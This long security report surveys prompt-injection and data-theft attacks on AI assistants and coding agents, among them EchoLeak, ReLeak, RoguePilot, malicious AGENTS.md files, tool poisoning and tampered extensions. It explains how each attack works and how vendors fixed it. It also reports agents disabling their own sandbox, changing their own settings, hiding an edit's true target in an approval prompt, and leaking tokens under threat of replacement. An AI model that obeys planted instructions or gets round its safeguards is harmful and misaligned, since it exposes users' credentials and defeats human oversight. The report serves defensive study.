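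Varonis found CoSnitch, another attack on the consumer site, largely by asking Copilot questions. Each time Copilot refused a request, it explained why, and the researchers used the explanation to plan the next question. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, they obtained a link that ran a prompt as soon as the victim clicked it. If the victim had connected Copilot to Gmail or Google Drive, the prompt could search those accounts too. Employees who connect a work account to their personal assistant could therefore expose company data through a product their employer never bought.

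CoSnitch also included an attack on Copilot's memory, where it stores facts about a user for later conversations. If a user asked Copilot to summarise a malicious web page, the page could add the attacker's instructions to this memory. Varonis warned that the instructions would survive a change of password and a new device, the usual steps after someone breaks into an account. The post by Embrace The Red describes a similar combination of data theft and altered memory, which Microsoft tracks as CVE-2026-24299, in Microsoft 365 Copilot itself.

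### Trusted services that fetch addresses for others

EchoLeak, SearchLeak and two of the three ReLeak routes got data out by having a Microsoft service request a web address that someone else had supplied. Security specialists call this misuse server-side request forgery, and Varonis notes that it has been a known type of flaw for over a decade.

Teams fetches outside content to display it in chats, and Bing has to fetch a picture before it can analyse it. This becomes a security risk when another part of the system treats the service's domain as safe. A content security policy checks only which domain the browser contacts first. If that domain will forward a request to any address, allowing it comes close to allowing every address. The relaying service is another confused deputy, because the attacker uses its permission to receive requests from the Copilot page.

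One fix is to find every such service and either remove it from the list or stop it from contacting unknown servers. This would take a company of Microsoft's size a long time, because different teams run Teams, Bing and SharePoint, and a team that adds a link preview to its product has little reason to think about Copilot. Even a complete review of the list would not have been enough, because the service that inspected the generated documents in ReLeak was never on it.

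Not every leak fits the pattern. The ReLeak sandbox connected directly to the attacker's server. Willison (2026) describes another exception in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that could email its own user without asking for approval. These emails could contain external images, which sent data to the attacker when the user opened the message. The data could include links that let anyone download the user's OneDrive files without logging in.

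Other vendors have had similar problems. The Hacker News summarises ZombieAgent, an attack on OpenAI's ChatGPT in which planted text gave the assistant a list of ready-made web addresses, one for each letter and digit and one for a space. To send out a password, ChatGPT opened the addresses in the order that spelled it, and the attacker read the password from the server's log. No single address contained private data, so a check for secrets in outgoing addresses would have found nothing. The attack worked through ChatGPT's connections to other applications and didn't require the user to click anything.

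ZombieAgent did not need a trusted relay such as Teams or Bing, because ChatGPT could open the addresses itself. Microsoft had restricted where the browser could load images from, so attackers looked for a trusted service that could get around the restriction. All of these cases involve the lethal trifecta, but the route an attacker uses to take data out depends on which routes the vendor has left open.

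The Hacker News lists many more examples. Researchers planted instructions for Google's Gemini Enterprise in a shared document, a calendar invitation or an email. In Anthropic's Claude for Excel, planted text could produce a spreadsheet formula that sent the file's data to an attacker. The list also includes Slack AI, Notion AI and Superhuman AI. These examples are good evidence that the weakness is general, but they can't show which vendor's product is safest, since researchers may spend more time on more widely used products.

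### How serious Microsoft rated the flaws, and how fast it fixed them

The table gives the CVSS scores and dates for the named Microsoft attacks. Where the report date is known only to within a few weeks, the last column gives the shortest and longest possible time to a fix.

| Attack and product | CVE | CVSS score | Clicks | Reported | Fixed | Disclosed | Report to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
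| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | CVE-2025-32711 | 9.3 | None | January 2025 | May 2025 | 11 June 2025 | About 4 months |
| Reprompt, Copilot Personal | – | – | One | – | Before disclosure | January 2026 | – |
| CoSnitch, Copilot Personal | CVE-2026-24301 | 8.8 | One | December 2025 | Before disclosure | 2026 | – |
| SearchLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | CVE-2026-42824 | 6.5 (Microsoft), 7.5 (National Vulnerability Database) | One | – | Before disclosure | 15 June 2026 | – |
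| ReLeak through the code sandbox, Microsoft 365 Copilot | CVE-2026-78501 | 8.6 | None | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | 3 December 2026 | 28 to 50 days |
| ReLeak through generated documents, Microsoft 365 Copilot | CVE-2026-124132 | Not public at disclosure | None | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 11 November 2026 | 3 December 2026 | 83 to 105 days |
| ReLeak through Bing, Microsoft 365 Copilot | CVE-2026-124115 | Not public at disclosure | None | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 15 November 2026 | 3 December 2026 | 87 to 109 days |

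EchoLeak's score comes from BeyondMachines' *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot AI called EchoLeak enabled data exfiltration*, the month it was fixed comes from Techworm, and the day it was disclosed comes from Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The dates of the ReLeak fixes come from Cato's timeline, as Infosecurity Magazine reports it.

SearchLeak's two CVSS scores differ because only Microsoft's counts the victim's click. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* explains that the National Vulnerability Database, which the U.S. government runs, assessed the flaw as needing no action by the victim. Varonis says the victim had to click a link, so Microsoft's 6.5 seems to be the correct score. The Next Web reports that Microsoft also labelled the flaw "critical" on its own severity scale, which is separate from CVSS.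 A security team that sorts flaws by CVSS score would therefore have put SearchLeak in the middle of its list, while one that used Microsoft's label would have put it at the top.

The ReLeak sandbox flaw scored higher than 7.5, the usual CVSS score for a zero-click flaw that only exposes data. This is probably because CVSS raises that score to 8.6 when a flaw in one component exposes data that belongs to another.

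Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak. It fixed the sandbox flaw in ReLeak within 50 days, but took at least nearly three months to fix each of the other two. The sandbox flaw may have been easier to fix because it was in one component, whereas the other two involved Copilot and a separate service. There are too few cases to tell whether Microsoft is getting faster.

The advantage of a hosted service is limited, because every customer has to wait for Microsoft to make the repair. Ravia says that, as far as his team knew, no administrator setting could have prevented EchoLeak. Even if someone had warned them, companies could have done nothing during those four months except switch Copilot off.

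### Has anyone used these attacks against a company?

No Microsoft customer is known to have lost data through EchoLeak, SearchLeak or ReLeak. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had exploited EchoLeak. Ravia goes further and says Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. For ReLeak, Infosecurity Magazine reports only that Cato was not aware of any affected customers. Cato can't see into Microsoft's systems or most companies' mailboxes, so its statement is much weaker evidence than one from Microsoft would be.

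The victim of an EchoLeak theft probably wouldn't have noticed it. SiliconANGLE notes that the attack gave no visible sign to the user or to administrators, and the email prevented Copilot from listing it as a source. The stolen data left through Microsoft's own services, so a company that monitored its network would have seen an employee's browser contacting Teams or Bing, which happens all day. The Silent Egress experiment also suggests that victims are unlikely to notice this kind of theft.

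The attacks leave some evidence. The malicious email stays in the mailbox unless someone deletes it, and once researchers have published a method, a company can search its old mail for messages that use it. Varonis recommends looking for Copilot search links that contain HTML or instructions about images, which may appear in a company's browsing records. Microsoft is in the best position to find evidence because its own servers sent the final request to the attacker. If it kept records of those requests, it could search them for web addresses that contained pieces of customers' mail.

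Criminals are therefore unlikely to have used EchoLeak on thousands of companies without anyone finding out. But a spy who targeted one finance director would have left only a single email in one mailbox, so the absence of reports is weak evidence that no such attack happened.

Security firms with products to sell found all the named Microsoft attacks in the table. Ravia ends his report on EchoLeak by recommending Aim's product, and Varonis ends its report on SearchLeak with an invitation to book a demonstration. This is a reason to be careful with the firms' predictions, though not to doubt that the flaws existed, since Microsoft acknowledged and repaired them. Varonis writes that flaws like SearchLeak "will become the backbone of enterprise attacks", but cites no case of a criminal using one.

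The attacks in the table also come from only two teams. The former Aim researchers found EchoLeak and ReLeak, and Varonis found the other three. The two teams probably missed some attacks, particularly since one of them returned to the same product after a year and found three new ones.

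## How can a coding assistant expose a developer's passwords and keys?

An attacker can learn about a company from a stolen email, but with a stolen key he can log in to its servers and act there until someone cancels the key. Coding agents run where many such keys are stored, and researchers have found several ways to make the agents leak them. Many of these attacks use indirect prompt injection, as EchoLeak did.

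### What is within an agent's reach

A coding agent usually runs on a machine that also holds the keys for the developer's other work. Cybersecurity360's *SneakPeek* lists what researchers at Noma Labs could have taken through a flaw in Anthropic's desktop program. The list includes SSH keys (used to log in to remote servers), credentials for Amazon's cloud, access tokens for GitHub and npm (a public library of JavaScript packages), and the token that keeps the developer logged in to Claude.

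A stolen cloud key may give a thief access to a customer database. A stolen npm publishing token can do wider damage, because the thief can use it to release a new version of the developer's package. Everyone who installs that version runs the thief's code, even if they have never used an AI assistant.

Developers also keep database settings and sometimes customer data on their own disks, where the code editor can reach all of it, according to the security firm OX Security, quoted in ITPro's *Millions of developers could be impacted by flaws in Visual Studio Code*. SpecterOps' *Blacklight* (2026) introduces a tool that maps the files that the agents Codex, Claude Code, Cursor and Google's Antigravity leave behind, often where any program running under the user's account can read them.

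Code editors add another risk because many of their features are older than the agents that now use them. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the researcher Ari Marzouk spent six months testing AI code editors and extensions and found more than 30 flaws, 24 of which have CVE numbers. Several of his attack methods worked on every product he tested. Marzouk says vendors ignored the underlying editor when they considered possible attacks, because its features had been there for years and seemed safe. For example, an editor that downloads files automatically does little harm while the developer decides what goes into the project, but it can leak secrets once an agent can choose the download address.

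### Issues and pull requests

RoguePilot, an attack on GitHub Codespaces, used a feature of this kind. Codespaces gives developers a ready-made cloud workspace with GitHub Copilot built in. A developer can open one from an issue, a note that reports a bug or asks for a feature. On a public project, anyone with an account can usually write an issue. Orca Security found that Copilot received the issue's description as a prompt as soon as the Codespace opened. The description can include comments that GitHub's page doesn't display, so a developer could see a harmless request for a dark mode while Copilot also received hidden instructions below it.

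The researchers wanted the token that GitHub creates for each Codespace. It usually lets its holder read and change the repository where the project's code is stored. The token was in a file outside the project folder, and Copilot's file tools were supposed to work only inside that folder. To get around this, the researchers submitted a pull request containing a symbolic link, a small file that points to another file. The planted instructions had Copilot load the pull request and open the link. Copilot's restriction checked only the location of the link itself, not the location of the file it pointed to.

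Copilot then wrote a data file that included a web address for its schema, a description of how the data should be arranged. The address pointed to the researchers' server and contained the token. The editor fetches schemas automatically, so it sent the token to that server.

Several boundaries failed in this attack. The assistant received a stranger's text as a prompt, as in SearchLeak, and neither the file restriction nor the editor stopped the theft. The automatic download was the easiest part to foresee. Orca's researcher had already worked with Marzouk on a flaw in Cursor that used the same feature, and Cursor responded by switching it off by default, but Codespaces still had it on.

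The Hacker News reported in February 2026 that Microsoft, which owns GitHub, had patched the flaw. Orca praises GitHub's response but does not describe the fix. Neither reports that an attacker used the method. The stolen token would normally have worked on only one repository, but if that repository held a widely used project, the token would have been enough to send malicious code to the project's users.

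A developer had to open the Codespace for RoguePilot to work. Agents in build pipelines often start without anyone's help. In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan, assisted by two researchers from Johns Hopkins University, published an attack on three of them, which he named "Comment and Control". SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* describes what happened in each case:

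- Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review checks proposed changes for security flaws. Instructions in the title of a pull request made it run commands, collect credentials and publish them as one of its security findings or in the pipeline's log.
- Google's Gemini CLI Action does routine coding tasks. Instructions in an issue's title and comments got it to reveal an API key, the secret that lets a program use a paid service. According to Guan's own account, which ThreatCluster republished, the key appeared in public on the issue page.
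- GitHub Copilot Agent writes code for issues that people assign to it. Guan hid the instructions in a comment that the page didn't display. Someone still had to assign the issue to Copilot, whereas the other two agents started automatically.

Copilot had the most protection. GitHub filtered secrets out of the agent's environment, scanned its output for secrets and restricted its network connections with a firewall, but Guan got past all three. Guan sent the stolen credentials out through GitHub itself, which a firewall can hardly block because the agent has to post its work there. Microsoft had the same difficulty with Teams and Bing, which its own content policy allowed.

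The boundary between strangers' text and the organisation's secrets failed because the agents handled both in the same environment and had tools to act on them. Guan argues that any agent with this combination is open to the attack, including those that read Slack messages or email. His three examples can't prove this for every product, but the argument follows from how the attack works and agrees with Willison's account of the lethal trifecta.

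All three companies confirmed the findings, but their repairs were narrow. Anthropic rated the flaw critical, paid Guan $100 and blocked one command, `ps`, which lists running programs. Google paid $1,337 and added warnings to the model's standing instructions. GitHub paid $500 and classified the problem as a known limitation of its design. Guan thinks the attack on Anthropic's agent would still work with different wording, though he did not attempt a full bypass after the fix. His objection to the repair is sound either way, because Anthropic could have given a program that reviews code for flaws only the tools it needs to read the code and write a report. SecurityWeek reports no criminal use of the method.

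### Requests on a forum

Agents also look for help on websites, where a stranger can openly ask them for a secret. RBC-Ukraine's *Дешеві ШІ-моделі зливають секрети частіше за дорогі* describes a test of this that the consultancy AE Studio ran during an internal hackathon. Nine coding agents had to repair a pricing service while guarding a secret token. They could use a forum where 24 other AI agents were posting. The forum offered the solution, but to get it, an agent had to hand over the token and run a setup script.

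The agents revealed the token in 15 percent of 181 trials and ran outside code in 24 percent. With ordinary forums, the figures were 2 percent and zero, so the forum's demands affected the agents' behavior. When the researchers threatened to replace an agent with another AI if it failed, 34 percent ran untrusted scripts, compared with 19 percent without the threat. Most agents admitted giving away the token only when the researchers asked them directly.

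GPT-6.1-Sol refused every such request in 50 trials, while the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3 were among the models that leaked most. AE Studio takes this as a warning to companies that choose models by price. The choice of model evidently matters, but comparing a few models from different companies can't show that price is the reason. Fifty refusals are also consistent with a true leak rate of up to about 6 percent, which would be high for an agent that runs all day.

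### The file an agent is supposed to obey

In these cases the agent should have treated the planted text as information. But developers write some of the text in a project to direct the agent. IT Brew describes AGENTS.md, a plain text file that explains how to build, test and contribute to a project. Codex, Cursor and several other tools read it automatically. Claude Code has an equivalent called CLAUDE.md.

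In October 2026, the firm Forever Security reported finding a malicious AGENTS.md file on a customer's computer. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* reports that the file was written for OpenAI's Codex and looked like a set of engineering guidelines. It was meant to get a coding agent to install function-color, an npm package from a malicious campaign that went unnoticed for about two years. Forever says its software stopped the agent in time, and npm has since removed the package.

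This is the clearest evidence that real attackers plant instructions for coding agents, but nobody knows how the file got onto the computer. Forever's researchers, Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, point out that a website can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click or permission. Operating systems warn people before running a downloaded program, but not before an agent reads a text file. Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a trusted folder, and Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there with Codex. About half of Forever's customers run a coding agent in that folder, but these companies bought a product for monitoring agents, and others may use agents differently.

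The researchers opened Codex in the folder and gave it an ordinary task. In more than 90 percent of attempts, it changed its own settings and ran what the file told it to install. For most of these tests, the researchers replaced the malicious package with a harmless program that opened a calculator. They ran the real package once, in an isolated virtual machine. The changed settings applied to the whole computer, so later Codex sessions would run the attacker's command even in unrelated projects.

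The researchers had to write their own file for Claude Code because the attacker's file targeted Codex. Their file contained instructions to save a small change to the agent's settings, presented as part of a company's internal network. The change would make Claude Code send its requests, along with the user's login token, to the attacker's server. Claude Code complied in about 50 percent of tests. The researchers used a captured token to access the account through Anthropic's service. In about a fifth of tests, they could also run code during the same session.

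The two success rates measure different things. The Codex attack installed a program, while the Claude Code attack redirected its traffic and used a different file written by different people. The researchers did find Claude much harder to fool, and it often refused suspicious changes. But a company can't use the percentages to work out how much safer it would be after switching, and Help Net Security doesn't report how many attempts they are based on.

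The attack exploits the assumption that a file's location shows who wrote it. The researchers argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as intended. They compare it to a browser that displays a phishing page. This excuses the vendors too easily, because OpenAI could refuse to treat Downloads as a project folder or require a person's approval whenever Codex changes its own settings. Either measure would make this attack harder, though it would not stop every malicious instruction file.

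Attackers can also deliver the file through a malicious dependency, a package that the project relies on. NVIDIA's AI red team showed that such a package could use AGENTS.md to direct Codex. NVIDIA acknowledges that this attacker can already run some code, so directing the agent extends an existing break-in. Backslash Security found that Codex followed the file without asking anyone to approve its commands when run in its mode for automated pipelines, where nobody is present to answer.

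It is hard to say how common such files are. *SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt injection research by Damianakis and Psounis, cites a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found injected instructions at more than 12,000, or about one in 100,000. It also cites a Google measurement of a 32 percent rise in malicious instructions on the web between November 2025 and February 2026. These figures cover instructions for any AI system, and most of those instructions may have nothing to do with coding.

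### An ordinary-looking repository

Developers download other people's repositories every day to try a library or assess a job candidate's work, and a cautious developer might look through the files before starting an agent. In mid-2026, Mozilla's 0DIN, a programme that looks for flaws in AI systems, demonstrated an attack on Claude Code through a repository that appeared clean. Inspecting a project before use gives little protection if an agent can turn harmless-looking contents into a harmful action. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) lists prompt injection, stolen credentials and a reverse shell among the dangers. A reverse shell is a connection from the victim's machine to the attacker's, through which the attacker can type commands. No criminal use of 0DIN's attack is publicly known, and Anthropic has not publicly tied a particular change in Claude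 Code to it.

In July 2026, researchers at the security firm Wiz described a weakness they called GhostApproval. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* says it affected six assistants. A malicious repository contained a symbolic link with an innocent name, much like the one in RoguePilot. When the agent edited what looked like a project file, it changed a file elsewhere on the machine. An attacker could use this to add their own SSH key to the machine's list of keys accepted for login.

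The limit on where the agent could write had failed, and some tools also hid this from the developer. Claude Code's written reasoning identified the link as leading to its own settings file, but its approval request mentioned only project settings. Windsurf saved the change before showing buttons to accept or reject it.

Amazon, Cursor and Google rated the flaw critical or high and fixed it. Anthropic rejected the report because the user had trusted the folder and approved the edit. It still added a warning around the time Wiz published, and current versions of Claude Code check where a link leads. Wiz found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

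### Browsers built into coding tools

Many coding tools now include a small browser so the agent can preview a website it is building or read documentation. An ordinary browser restricts every page because any page could be hostile. A page can't run commands on the computer, a page opened from the disk can't read the user's other files, and only the browser controls what the address bar shows. Vendors relaxed these rules to make their built-in browsers more useful to agents.

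Forever Security published a study of five such browsers on 29 October 2026. It found a way to break at least one of the rules in each browser, as Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* explains.

| Tool | What a malicious page or file could do | Vendor's response | State on 29 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Have the agent run a hidden command after one key press | Patched it on 1 October, three weeks after the report, without replying to the researchers | Fixed |
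| GitHub Copilot | Show a false address above a fake login form | Fixed it on 13 October, before Forever had filed a report | Fixed |
| Claude Desktop | Read files anywhere on the disk | Declined Forever's report, but accepted one that Noma filed a day later | Fixed |
| VS Code | Read files anywhere on the disk | Microsoft declined the report | Open |
| OpenAI Codex | Read files anywhere on the disk | No reply to a report of 27 July | Open |

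Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft appears to have announced a fix since then.

The attack on the last three tools began with a project that looked like a financial report. The developer asked the assistant to set it up, and the assistant offered a link to one of the project's pages. After one click, the page could read the disk without showing anything unusual. Claude Desktop and VS Code limited a page to its project folder, but the limit didn't cover web workers, which are scripts a page can run in the background. Codex had no such limit. On the researchers' own machine, the attack collected SSH keys, npm tokens and `.env` files and sent them out.

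Even a model that never followed a planted instruction would not have prevented these thefts, because the model only set up the project and displayed a link, which is reasonable when someone asks for it. Noma's SneakPeek attack on Claude's preview pane supports this. According to Cybernews' *Claude Code's preview pane could leak your secrets*, a developer only had to download a repository and ask Claude to review a report in it. The program opened the report in its preview pane, and a script in the file ran. Files larger than 256 KB went through a separate part of the program, where the rule against scripts didn't apply. Anthropic rated the flaw 8.7 under CVSS 4.0. Noma got around Anthropic's first fix with a web worker, and Anthropic then released a fuller one. Cybersecurity360 dates the fix to August.

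The Cursor attack depended much more on the agent's behaviour. A web page showed a button labelled "Start setup", with a command for the agent hidden behind it. The agent asked to run the command, and the developer had to press Enter. When Cursor's sandbox blocked the command, the agent switched the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing on the page told it to. The command only opened a calculator, and the attack didn't work every time. Still, a sandbox gives limited protection if the agent inside can turn it off. Weizman says his team also saw agents turn off the sandbox without asking for permission in its work on the Downloads folder.

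The study describes tests, and no criminal is known to have used any of the five flaws. KIberblick's *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar* (2026) notes that Forever sells software that monitors agents, so its report is also advertising, but adds that the technical details are documented well enough to follow. Cursor and GitHub repaired their flaws, which is further evidence that at least those two were real.

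### Does trusting a folder mean accepting the risk?

Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever's reports, citing Workspace Trust, the prompt that asks a developer whether to trust a project folder. Their argument has some force, because a project can contain scripts that run when the developer builds or tests it, and a malicious script can read SSH keys without a browser. Someone who trusts a hostile project may lose those keys anyway, and a vendor can't repair every consequence of that decision.

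Weizman answers that developers have no real choice. Refusing to trust a project in an AI tool "makes it unusable, so everyone just hits 'Trust'", he told Help Net Security. He concludes that the prompt gives users "zero protection". This is too strong, since anyone who declines gets some protection, and he doesn't say how many people accept. But he is probably right about the usual case, because a developer who wants help with a project has to decide whether to trust it before the agent has examined anything, with little information to base the decision on.

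The vendors' own products also weaken their argument. Claude Desktop and VS Code tried to limit a page to files in its project folder even after the developer had trusted the project. That limit would have little purpose if trusting a folder meant giving its pages access to the whole disk. Anthropic also accepted a report that Noma filed on 24 July, one day after Forever filed the report that Anthropic declined. The reports may have differed in ways that justified this, but Anthropic evidently didn't think that trust in a folder excused every flaw in the preview.

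Weizman recommends that teams using Codex or VS Code go through the list of trusted projects on each machine and check those projects' HTML files for the pattern his firm published. This can find copies of the known attack but is less likely to find rewritten versions, and it has to be repeated whenever a developer trusts another project.

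## What risks come with plugins, extensions and tool connections?

Most people add third-party software to their assistant, for example to connect it to a database or teach it how their company works. These add-ons often get the same access as the assistant. Users install them willingly, so an attacker who controls one doesn't need to send an email or plant a file in a project.

A malicious add-on may contain hostile code, which runs on the computer like any other malware, or hostile text, which does nothing until a model reads and follows it. The difference matters for defence because ordinary malware scanners often miss instructions written in plain prose, as *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) notes.

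### What an assistant loads

A developer who uses Claude Code inside the code editor Cursor first installs an extension, a program that adds features to the editor, from an online marketplace. She may then add plugins to the assistant itself. GitHub (2026) says a plugin for the command-line version of its Copilot can bundle MCP servers, agents, skills and hooks. A skill is a set of written instructions for one kind of task, often with scripts attached. A hook is a command that runs automatically at a set moment, such as the start of a session. Each part may have a different author, who can change it later. Together, these parts form the assistant's supply chain.

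Red Hat (2026) warns that every part of a Claude Code plugin runs without a sandbox and with all the user's permissions. It adds that updates are not verified, so anyone who reinstalls a plugin gets whatever its author published most recently.

Plugins are becoming easier to move between assistants. *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division, Vercel and Cursor's maker Anysphere published a common format, Agent Plugins 1.0, in August 2026. The shared format saves developers work, but it could also let an attacker write one malicious plugin for several products.

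### The tampered Claude Code extension

On 29 October 2026, Cursor's marketplace distributed a version of the Claude Code extension that someone had altered to give an attacker access to the user's computer. It was available for about 11 hours and affected at most 5,000 users, according to CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*. Cursor said Anthropic had not built the altered version.

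Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* describes the security firm Phorion's analysis of a poisoned Claude Code extension. The hostile code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension. It added the attacker's SSH key to the keys the machine accepts for login, then opened a connection to the attacker's server that the attacker could use to reach the machine. If the connection failed, the code retried about every 60 seconds. It also set itself to run whenever the computer restarted. The rest of the extension looked like the genuine one, so users probably saw Claude Code working normally.

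The code also sent the attacker the user's name, email address and machine name, along with the names, but not the values, of up to 40 environment variables that appeared to hold secrets. The attacker could have used the variable names to identify which machines had cloud keys and were worth searching first.

The attacker probably could not log in to most machines. Logging in required the computer's SSH service to be running, and Cursor said the extension usually lacked the administrator rights to switch it on. Phorion also found that a coding mistake often made the extension skip this step on Macs. Developers who already had remote login switched on were still exposed. The figure of 5,000 is an upper limit on how many people received the extension, and the attacker may have entered far fewer machines.

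Cursor removed the extension, had the attacker's server taken offline and rebuilt its marketplace. Uninstalling the extension was not enough, because its code had left separate scripts behind. Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026) reports that Cursor advised the extension's users to replace every credential stored on their machines.

It is still unclear how the attacker got in. Phorion said it had found the extension on Open VSX, a public registry run by the non-profit Eclipse Foundation. Editors such as Cursor and Windsurf rely on Open VSX because Microsoft reserves its marketplace for its own products. But Ax Sharma of Manifold Security disputes that the copy on Open VSX was compromised, and Cursor's notice names only its own marketplace. Cursor also replaced its access keys, which suggests it suspected a break-in there. Punto Informatico's *Estensione Claude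 Code di Cursor installa backdoor SSH* points out that Cursor has not explained the intrusion, and that Anthropic said its systems and staff laptops were not compromised.

Open VSX serves many editors, so a malicious extension there could reach far more people than one in Cursor's marketplace. In March, Eclipse Foundation's *Open VSX Registry surpasses 300 million monthly downloads* (2026) listed Cursor, Amazon's Kiro and Google's Antigravity among the registry's users.

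### Imitations and missing extensions

Attackers have imitated trusted extensions more often than they have altered them. In July 2025 the security firm Kaspersky reported that a developer had lost $500,000 in cryptocurrency after installing a fake Cursor extension for the programming language Solidity. According to SC Media's *Fake Visual Studio Code extension for Cursor led to $500K theft*, the fake ranked above the genuine extension in search results despite having fewer downloads, perhaps because its author had updated it more recently. After Open VSX removed it, another fake appeared under a developer name that differed from the real one by one letter, and the two letters looked identical in Cursor's font.

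The code editors Cursor, Windsurf and Antigravity sometimes recommended extensions that were missing from the Open VSX registry, because they had inherited Microsoft's list. Anyone could claim the missing names. The security firm Koi claimed several with harmless placeholders, and one of them, for the database PostgreSQL, attracted at least 500 installs, according to The Hacker News' *VS Code Forks Recommend Missing Extensions* (2026). The three vendors have since fixed this, but attackers can still use the same trick by registering software package names that a model invents.

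Open VSX now checks extensions before publication for imitated names, exposed secrets and known malicious code. These checks should help against fakes like the bogus Solidity extension. They are weaker against an attacker who takes over a genuine listing, which is a realistic danger. In October 2025 the Eclipse Foundation revoked leaked Open VSX publishing tokens that could have let a thief change other people's extensions (The Hacker News, *Eclipse Foundation Revokes Leaked Open VSX Tokens Following Wiz Discovery*, 2025).

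Sharma likewise says of the Claude Code extension that checking the publisher's name "doesn't help when the publisher is real." He recommends watching what an extension does, since a coding extension has no good reason to add someone's SSH key to a machine. Such monitoring would probably have caught the October attack, but it is harder to apply to an agent because an agent's ordinary work includes running commands and changing files.

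### Malware that puts the assistant to work

The altered Claude Code extension didn't need Claude at all. Two attacks in the summer of 2025 tried to use the assistant itself.

In July 2025, someone got a malicious change into the public code of Amazon's Q Developer extension for VS Code. Amazon's review did not stop the change, and the company released it in version 1.84.0. The change included a prompt instructing the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon said a syntax error in the attacker's code had kept it from running and that no customer resources were affected. It traced the intrusion to an access token in its build system that had broader permissions than it needed.

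A month later, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building JavaScript software, on npm. When someone installed one, a script looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q on the machine. It switched off approval requests for any it ran and prompted them to list files likely to contain secrets or cryptocurrency wallets. The malware then uploaded what it collected to a new public repository in the victim's GitHub account. The assistants were unmodified, and the victims had installed them for ordinary work.

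The Nx malware could have searched for these files without an assistant, and it also took GitHub and npm tokens directly. Using an assistant saved the attackers from writing a detailed search program, and it replaced code that a scanner might have recognised as malicious with a request in plain English. But that part of the theft would fail if the model refused the request, which attackers can't rule out. Companies can't rely on the approval request to prevent this kind of theft, because any program running under the user's account could start the assistant without it.

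Trent describes a later family of self-spreading malware called Shai-Hulud. Some of these programs add a hook to Claude Code's settings that runs the malware at the start of every session, and removing the infected package doesn't remove the hook. He also cites an intrusion, reported by the security firm Mandiant in September 2026, in which an attacker took over an active coding-assistant session at a software provider. The assistant recommended a malicious package, which stole login tokens after someone installed it. The attacker then released Shai-Hulud, which spread to about 100 of the company's internal repositories.

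### Hostile instructions in a tool's description

In a tool poisoning attack, the developer of an MCP server hides instructions for the model in a tool's description. The security firm Invariant Labs demonstrated the method in 2025. Own Your AI's *How to Vet AI Agent Plugins & Skills (2026 Security Guide)* (2026) mentions one example in which a malicious server got an assistant to send out a user's entire WhatsApp message history.

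The malicious server had no access to WhatsApp, but the user had also connected the assistant to a legitimate server that did. The malicious server's description contained instructions for the model on using the legitimate server's tools. A server's text can therefore influence how the model uses the tools of all the other connected servers, although a user might expect the server's author to control only that server's tools.

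A tool description is usually in the context whenever the server is connected, whatever the user asks about. In EchoLeak, by contrast, Copilot's search had to retrieve the email first. The user may see only the tool's name, and a remote server's author can change the description after the user has approved it.

Prompt injection is harder to prevent in skills, because they are meant to instruct the model. A filter can look for commands in an email, where they are unusual, but a skill consists largely of commands. Red Hat calls malicious text in an otherwise legitimate skill a form of prompt injection from a source the user already trusts, and says no automated defence covers it.

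Hostile text can also bring in hostile code. In a demonstration by the security firm SentinelOne, described by Red Sky Alliance, a harmless-looking plugin included a skill for managing a project's software libraries. When a developer asked for a common Python library, the skill had the agent install an altered copy from the attacker's source. The library worked as expected, so the developer had no obvious reason to investigate. The skill stayed active in later sessions and could do the same again.

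Agents often follow the instructions in such skills. Vaughan reports that Yang and colleagues tested 2,826 malicious skill files, and the attacks succeeded about 96 percent of the time on Google's Gemini CLI and 72 to 74 percent of the time on Qwen Code. These rates apply once an agent has a malicious skill and don't show how likely anyone is to install one. Results from these two agents may also not apply to others.

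### The GitHub MCP case

A legitimate server with accurate tool descriptions can still pass on a stranger's instructions in its output. Invariant Labs demonstrated this in May 2025 with GitHub's official MCP server, which lets an assistant read and change a user's projects.

In the demonstration, the user had a public repository and several private ones. An attacker posted an issue in the public repository that contained instructions for an assistant. When the user asked the assistant to look at the open issues, it fetched the attacker's issue through the MCP server, followed the instructions, and read the private repositories. It then included private information in a pull request in the public repository, where the attacker could read it.

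The server contained no malware, and GitHub's permission checks worked as designed. They allowed the assistant's requests because its token covered all the user's repositories. This one server also provided all three parts of the lethal trifecta, and the data could leave through the public pull request.

A narrower token would have stopped the theft. GitHub lets users create tokens limited to selected repositories and actions. With a token for the public repository alone, the assistant could still have read the issue and followed the instructions, but GitHub would have blocked its request for the private files even if the model didn't recognise the attack.

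A read-only token for every repository would have helped less. It would have blocked the pull request, but the private files would still have entered the context, and the assistant might have had another way to send them out, such as a web browser. Even with a token limited to one repository, a planted issue could still lead the assistant to alter the public project's code if the token allows changes.

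Limiting each token to one project is inconvenient. A developer who works on ten projects would need to switch tokens or create a separate connection for each, and a task that involves both a private and a public project needs access to both. Many people will prefer one broad token that always works. Amazon's experience with the Q extension suggests that even engineers at a large company can leave a token with more access than it needs.

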